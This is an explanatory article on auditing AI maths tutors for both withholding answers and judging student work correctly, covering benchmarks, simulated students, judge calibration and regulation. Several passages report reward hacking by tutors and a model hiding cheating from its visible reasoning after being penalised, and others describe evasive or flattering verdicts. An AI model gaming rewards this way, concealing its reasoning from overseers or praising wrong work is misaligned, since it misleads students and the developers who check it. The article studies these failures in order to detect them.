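| An LLM judge approves | Exploit the judge's errors | Check with another judge and with people |

Researchers have seen several of these happen. The tutor in *ClinTutor-R1* learned to reveal the diagnosis early when the reward emphasised whether the group of students eventually reached it. During development, Macina and colleagues found tutors telling the student the answer and asking them to repeat it, which put the answer in the student's own notes. Other tutors wrote messages with no content and were credited with what the student worked out alone.

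A tutor can also look safe in a test because it sends empty messages. One untrained 4-billion-parameter model leaked the solution in only 17% of conversations, fewer than the trained version, but 70% of its messages to the student were empty because it had used up its token limit on private reasoning.

If the tutor also earned a bonus for the verdict in every message, it could drag out the conversation and repeat "not right yet". Giving the bonus only once for each new attempt would prevent that. An exam that students take later without help is much harder to game, but it takes months and needs real students. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month school experiment in which reinforcement learning chose each student's next practice problem. Those students did better on such an exam than students given a fixed sequence, but the system did not learn to judge their attempts.

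### Leaving the private reasoning alone

A penalty for leaking the solution should apply only to the tutor's visible reply, because the tutor often has to work out the answer in its private reasoning before it can judge the student's attempt. Macina and colleagues' tutor doesn't receive the reference solution, so it must solve each problem itself. Their system removes the private reasoning before the judges read the conversation, so the tutor can write 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 in its reasoning without penalty.

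Penalising a tutor for what it writes in its reasoning could also teach it to hide what it is doing. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported that when they penalised a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning on programming tasks, it learned to leave the cheating out of its reasoning but still cheated often. A tutor penalised for writing the answer in its private reasoning might likewise leave the answer out but still base its hints on it. A developer investigating a wrong verdict would then have less evidence of its cause.

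Limiting the length of a tutor's reasoning is less risky than penalizing its content, but it may still affect judging. Macina and colleagues reduce the reward when private reasoning exceeds a set length, partly to keep the tutor fast. In their training environment, the largest model's reasoning shrank from 427 to 57 tokens (pieces of text about as long as a short word) per message, and its rating for factual correctness fell from 4.77 to 4.56 out of 5. On real tutoring problems from MathDial, its reasoning shrank less and the rating held steady. The drop may be due to chance, but a developer who shortens a tutor's reasoning should check its verdicts on long or unusual attempts, which take the most reasoning to judge.

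## How can a tutor be tested on both duties?

A test of both duties must check each reply for both a leaked solution and a correct verdict, and count the replies that give no verdict. The main published benchmarks each cover only part of this. A school or developer can cover the rest with an audit built from a few hundred real student attempts, but the result depends on how realistic the test students are and how reliable the judge is.

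### Twelve kinds of conversation

The audit crosses four kinds of attempt with three kinds of student. For the fence problem, the attempts might be these:

| Attempt | Right verdict | What the tutor should keep back | How a student might dispute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 2y − 10 = 500 | Right | Nothing | "My friend got something else" |
| 2x + 2y = 510 | Right | Nothing | "The book has a minus 10, so mine must be wrong" |
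| 2x + 2y + 10 = 500 | Wrong | That the 10 should be subtracted | "My notes say to add the gate" |
| 2x + 2y − 10 = 500, because the gate "uses up" fence | Equation right, reason wrong | Why the 10 is subtracted | "It's right, so who cares why?" |

A cooperative student submits the attempt and tries to use the hints. A student who presses for the answer demands it, invents a reason for needing it or claims to be out of time. A disputing student challenges whatever verdict the tutor gives.

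A tutor should sometimes change its judgment when a student objects. For example, if it has wrongly rejected 2x + 2y = 510, it should accept the equation when the student explains, "I added 10 to both sides." The auditor therefore needs two objections for each attempt, one with no mathematical content and one with the best argument available.

For each reply, the auditor records the verdict as right, wrong, missing or "can't tell", and notes whether the reply reveals the final answer, a decisive step or neither. A reply passes if its verdict is right and it reveals nothing it should withhold. If the tutor tells the student it will postpone its verdict for a turn, the auditor scores the verdict in the next reply. The first reply is worth scoring because some students leave at that point, and the last because it comes after the student has applied pressure.

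### A tutor that never commits itself

Suppose three tutors each reply to 400 attempts, 100 of each kind. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Tutor | No leak | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict | Right verdict and no leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 400 | 0 | 0 | 400 | 0 |
| Plain-spoken | 384 | 352 | 32 | 16 | 340 |
| Answer-giving | 200 | 376 | 24 | 0 | 190 |

The evasive tutor answers every attempt with "Interesting! How did you get there?" It gets a perfect score on a leak test and on a test that counts only false verdicts. It fails only when the auditor counts missing verdicts. The answer-giving tutor judges student work best but leaks the solution whenever there is one to leak.

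Real tutors sometimes behave like the evasive one. In 2025, Scale Labs tested ChatGPT's study mode on TutorBench, its set of tutoring tasks. In one task, a student claimed that winter cold breaks down the pigment in an Arctic fox's coat, when in fact heat does. Study mode's reply included a question about what happens to the pigment in warmer and colder months, but no statement that the claim was wrong. The reply met only one of the ten items on the task's checklist, the rule against stating the answer.

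In another task, a student had to find how far an elk's weight was from a predicted value. The student rounded too early and got 10 kg instead of 8.13 kg, but study mode's feedback described the work as "a solid and accurate solution". Scale Labs chose these examples to show where study mode fell short, so they don't show how often it fails in these ways.

### What the existing benchmarks reward

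*Unifying AI Tutor Evaluation* (Maurya, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2024) introduced MRBench, a benchmark that comes close to scoring both duties together. People rated tutors' replies in 192 mathematics conversations on eight dimensions: whether the reply identifies the mistake, locates it, withholds the answer, gives useful guidance, makes the next step clear, fits the conversation, encourages the student and sounds human. But every conversation ends with a student's mistake or confusion, so a tutor that told every student they were wrong would lose no points for its verdicts.

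MRBench also reports each dimension separately, so its scores don't show exactly how often a tutor did both jobs. GPT-4 identified the mistake in 94% of its replies and withheld the answer in 53%, so it did both in between 47% and 53%. The novice human tutors withheld the answer in 80% of their replies but identified the mistake in only 43%, so they did both in between 23% and 43%. Their replies were often as vague as "this is a good try".

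*MathTutorBench*, by Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2025), tests the two duties in separate tasks. In one, the model labels 2,004 student solutions, half of them right, as right or wrong. In another, it writes the tutor's next message, and a small scoring model compares this with a real teacher's message. The scoring model was trained on pairs of replies to score guiding questions higher than replies that contain parts of the solution. In a check on 482 pairs, it scored an expert teacher's reply higher than a novice's 84% of the time. A model could do well on both tasks without telling students in its messages whether their work is right.

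TutorBench's checklists give 5 points for an important item and 1 for a minor one, and deduct 5 for some forbidden behaviours. In some hint tasks, the tutor must address the student's error and loses points for stating the final answer, so these tasks test both duties on one reply. In the feedback tasks, by contrast, the tutor is supposed to supply the correction, and every student solution is wrong.

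Tutors can also lose points on the checklists for withholding information. The fox task's checklist gave credit for hints about hormones and day length, which a strict leak test would probably forbid. Study mode scored 46.9% overall, compared with 55.3% for GPT-5 without it. Scale Labs attributes part of the gap to study mode's tendency to stop partway and ask a question, because the benchmark scores only one reply.

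*EduGuardBench*, by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), tests little of either duty. In 2,636 questions, the model picks the good replies from a prepared list, which shows whether it can recognise good teaching but not whether it teaches well. It earns 1 point for the full set, half a point for an incomplete one and nothing if it includes a bad reply. Another 801 prompts ask for help with harmful acts or cheating, such as ghost-writing, but a tutor that refuses to write an essay may still give away the answer to an equation or misjudge a student's solution.

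*MMTutorBench* (2025), which covers mathematics problems with images, penalises a tutor for giving the full solution instead of the next step. *EduFair-Bench* limits disclosure much more strictly, but Zhao and colleagues mark its rating for recognising mistakes "not applicable" when the student is right, so the rating can't show that a tutor has rejected correct work.

| Benchmark | Disclosure it penalises | How it tests the verdict | Both on one reply? |
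|---|---|---|---|
| MRBench | The final answer | Mistakes only | Yes, but with separate scores |
| MathTutorBench | Parts of the solution | Separate right-or-wrong task | No |
| TutorBench | The final answer, in some hint tasks | Checklist items, mostly about errors | In some hint tasks |
| EduGuardBench | Help with cheating | Choice among prepared replies | No |
| EduFair-Bench | Any decisive step | Mistakes only | Yes, but with separate scores |

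These benchmarks help narrow down a list of models. None of them measures how often a tutor confirms a valid alternative while withholding what it should, so a good score on all five would not replace the audit.

### How far to trust a simulated student

Simulated students are poor substitutes for real ones, though they are cheap and can be used for any number of sessions. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference using about 2,000 online chats in which human tutors helped middle-school students with mathematics on Eedi. At each turn of the test chats, a language model wrote the student's next message, and the researchers compared it with what the real student had written.

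| Simulated student | Same kind of message | Right or wrong as in the real chat | Same mistake, when the student made one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, told to act as a student | 50% | 59% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on real chats | 68% | 58% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1, given a summary of that same chat | 51% | 68% | 19% |

Even with a summary of the student's behavior, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake less than a fifth of the time. The plain instructions in the first row came almost unchanged from the tutor-training experiment by Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues, so the weakness affects training as well as testing.

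The 2% overstates the problem for an audit. A real student might make a different mistake on another day, and Scarlatos and colleagues accept that nobody knows how high a perfect simulation would score. An audit also needs only a realistic mix of messages, not a prediction of one child's next message. But the simulated students failed to provide that mix too. The prompted models answered correctly too often and rarely strayed off topic. One version averaged 11 words per message, while real students averaged four. A test with such students would include too few wrong attempts, and the messages would be too easy for the tutor to interpret.

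Adak and colleagues list other ways in which a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is. The student's confusion may be fake and disappear as soon as the tutor gives a hint, or its instructions may contain the answer. If the same model plays the student and judges the replies, it may favour the same style in both roles.

The safest test takes the opening attempts from real students and simulates only what follows. Two teachers can label each attempt, or code can do it where the mathematics allows. Simulated students are better for finding failures than for estimating how common they are. If one of them persuades the tutor to reveal the equation, the tutor has a real weakness. But a school can't use the share of simulated conversations that end in a leak to predict what share of its own students will get the answer.

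### Checking the judge against people

Teachers can't read thousands of replies, so a language model usually does most of the scoring. Before relying on it, the auditor should have at least two teachers label a sample of replies without seeing the model's labels or each other's. The sample should contain plenty of leaks and false verdicts, even if these are rare in use.

Simple agreement is a misleading measure here. If 5% of replies leak, a judge that always answers "no leak" agrees with the teachers 95% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

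kappa = (agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The useless judge scores (0.95 − 0.95) ÷ 0.05 = 0. Reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for leaks, false verdicts and missing verdicts is even more informative. Kadir's panel, for instance, had high specificity because it passed almost every clean reply, but low sensitivity because it caught only about one leak in ten.

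With both figures, an auditor can correct the leak rate that the judge reports:

true rate ≈ (flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge flags 6% of replies, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the corrected leak rate is (0.06 − 0.02) ÷ (0.80 − 0.02), or about 5%. The accuracy of this correction depends on the labelled sample. If that sample contains 20 leaks and the judge catches 18, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%.

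As with marking, it is fair to compare a judge's agreement with people to how well people agree with each other. In a check of 250 TutorBench tasks, the language-model judge agreed with human experts on 78% of the checklist ratings, slightly more often than the experts agreed with each other. On the most important items, the judge scored an F1 of 0.82 against the experts' majority vote, while the best single expert scored 0.91. The two small models that Maurya and colleagues tried as judges did far worse, and their ratings mostly correlated negatively with people's ratings.

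A judge can also look better than it is if researchers test it on the same replies they used to choose or tune it. Jiang and colleagues compared several models on 200 replies that people had labelled and kept the one that agreed best with the labels, with a kappa of about 0.88. Its agreement on new replies is likely to be a little lower, because the top score in such a comparison is usually partly due to chance. Zhao and colleagues report agreement of 0.79 to 1.00 on 180 tutor turns, but these came from only 18 conversations, which they also seem to have used to refine the scoring rules. An auditor should set aside a second set of labelled replies and use it once, after settling on the judge and its instructions.

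The judge's individual errors are worth reading too. Zhao and colleagues found that their judge gave credit for a guiding question even when the tutor had answered it in the same message. In an audit, a mistake like that would make a tutor that gives away answers look Socratic.

### How many tests are enough

A tutor that passes 300 tests without a failure may still fail about 1% of the time. If its true failure rate were 1%, it would have a 0.99 to the 300th power, or about 5%, chance of passing all 300. The 95% upper bound on its failure rate is therefore about 1%. For any large number of tests without a failure, the bound is about 3 divided by the number of tests, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests without a failure. If the tutor fails three of 300 tests, its observed failure rate is 1% and the upper bound is about 2.6%.

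The same arithmetic applies to each part of the audit. If an auditor spreads 300 tests evenly over the twelve kinds of conversation, each kind gets 25, and a kind with no failures could still have a true failure rate of 11%. The auditor may do better to put more tests where failure is likely or harmful, such as wrong attempts by students who dispute the verdict, and to report the results for each kind separately.

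All this assumes that the tests are independent, and variants of one problem are not. A tutor that accepts 2x + 2y + 10 = 500 will probably also accept 2x + 2y + 12 = 620 when the yard has 620 feet of fencing and a 12-foot gate. The second test adds little information. The usual adjustment divides the number of tests by

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of variants of each problem, and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With 30 problems and ten variants of each, a ρ of 0.5 makes the divisor 5.5, so the 300 tests count as about 55 independent ones and the upper bound rises from 1% to about 5%. If ρ is 1, they count as only 30 and the bound is almost 10%. An auditor who has seen no failures can't estimate ρ from the results, so the cautious choice is to count problems rather than conversations. Repeated runs of the same conversation and successive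 turns within it raise the same difficulty.

The problems also have to be new to the tutor, not ones that the developer has already used to repair the prompt.

### Subjects and groups of students

An overall error rate can hide a subject in which the tutor is unreliable. If 80% of the attempts are algebra and 20% are proofs, and the tutor misjudges 1% of the algebra and 11% of the proofs, its overall error rate is 3%. A teacher of proofs who relied on that figure would underestimate the tutor's errors almost fourfold.

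The same can happen with groups of students. *EduFair-Bench* had five models tutor a simulated student in mathematics, physics and chemistry, and changed only how the tutor's instructions described the student, for example as native-born or an immigrant. It measures differences with the *rank-biserial correlation*, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one group did better than the other on the same questions, so a value of 0.28 does not mean a gap of 28 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues treat values of at least 0.10 in either direction as large enough to matter.

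The largest differences were in physics. The average of five tutoring ratings differed between students described as native English speakers and other students by 0.28 for DeepSeek-R1-70B and 0.21 for GPT-5-mini. For DeepSeek's recognition of mistakes, the difference was 0.63, with a plausible range of 0.35 to 0.91. Immigration also mattered in physics, while gender and family income mostly had smaller effects. GPT-5-mini also leaked answers more often to some groups than to others. Even a name alone, such as Michael or Ji-Yoon, produced differences, mainly in physics.

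The averages probably exaggerate the problem somewhat because they ignore the direction of each difference, so chance differences add up instead of cancelling out. The strongest single results are harder to dismiss. Better tutoring also didn't guarantee fairness. In all three subjects, the results of TutorRL-7B, which was trained to withhold answers, varied more by students' first language than those of the general model it started from.

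The student's own instructions never changed in these comparisons, so they can't show whether a tutor misjudges sound reasoning in imperfect English. That may be the greater danger for students who are learning the language. An audit should compare the tutor's verdicts on the same attempt written in fluent English and in a second-language learner's words. Such pairs require far fewer tests than separate samples. With only 50 unrelated attempts from each group, a difference between error rates of 5% and 10% could easily be due to chance. Developers can also leave names and backgrounds out of the tutor's instructions, since the tutor needs neither to judge an equation.

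### After the tutor is in use

Real students will do things that no audit covered, so the school or developer needs to record each attempt, the tutor's verdict, its full reply and the model version. Because these are children's messages, the record should leave out names where possible, and the school should set a date for deleting it.

Teachers can then re-mark a random sample each week without seeing the tutor's verdicts. They should sample approvals and rejections separately. Suppose the tutor approves 4,000 attempts in a week and rejects 1,000. Teachers re-mark 100 of each and find four false approvals and 12 false rejections. That suggests about 160 false approvals and 120 false rejections overall. On these estimates, about 1,040 attempts were wrong: the 160 false approvals and 880 correct rejections. The tutor approved about 15% of those wrong attempts, although only 4% of its approvals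 were false.

Students also need a simple way to appeal a verdict to a teacher. Appeals will mostly uncover over-rejection, since students rarely notice over-validation. A fall in appeals may mean students have given up on the tutor, so appeals can't replace the random sample.

A model update can change a tutor's behaviour overnight, as OpenAI's overly agreeable GPT-4o update did in April 2025. The developer should stay on a fixed version where the supplier allows it, and repeat the audit before switching. The most sensitive comparison is to run both versions on the same student attempts and count only the verdicts that changed. If 15 of 300 verdicts go from right to wrong and four go from wrong to right, accuracy has fallen by less than four percentage points, but a split at least that uneven would happen by chance only about one time in fifty. The developer should run the same test when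 the prompt, the checker or the release gate changes.

### What the EU and the UK government ask for

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes AI systems meant to evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk, including those that use the results to steer a student's learning. A tutor that judges attempts and chooses the next exercise accordingly seems to fit this description. The Act exempts some systems that do only a narrow or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people.

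Suppliers of high-risk systems must manage risks, use suitable data, keep technical documentation, make the system log its activity and allow human oversight. They must also state how accurate the system is and, where appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups of people. Schools that use such a system must assign competent people to oversee it and keep any logs they control for at least six months. The Act sets no maximum rate of false verdicts, so a supplier has to choose a standard and defend it. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027.

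In England, the Department for Education addresses withholding more directly in its product safety standards for generative AI, which it expanded in January 2026. Under these standards, which are guidance rather than law, products for learners should give hints and partial steps before a full answer, and should ask for the learner's own input first. A hint ladder fits this guidance well, and the tutor doesn't have to withhold the answer for ever. But a tutor could follow the guidance without ever telling a student whether an attempt is right, so a school that wants clear verdicts should write that requirement into its contract with the supplier.
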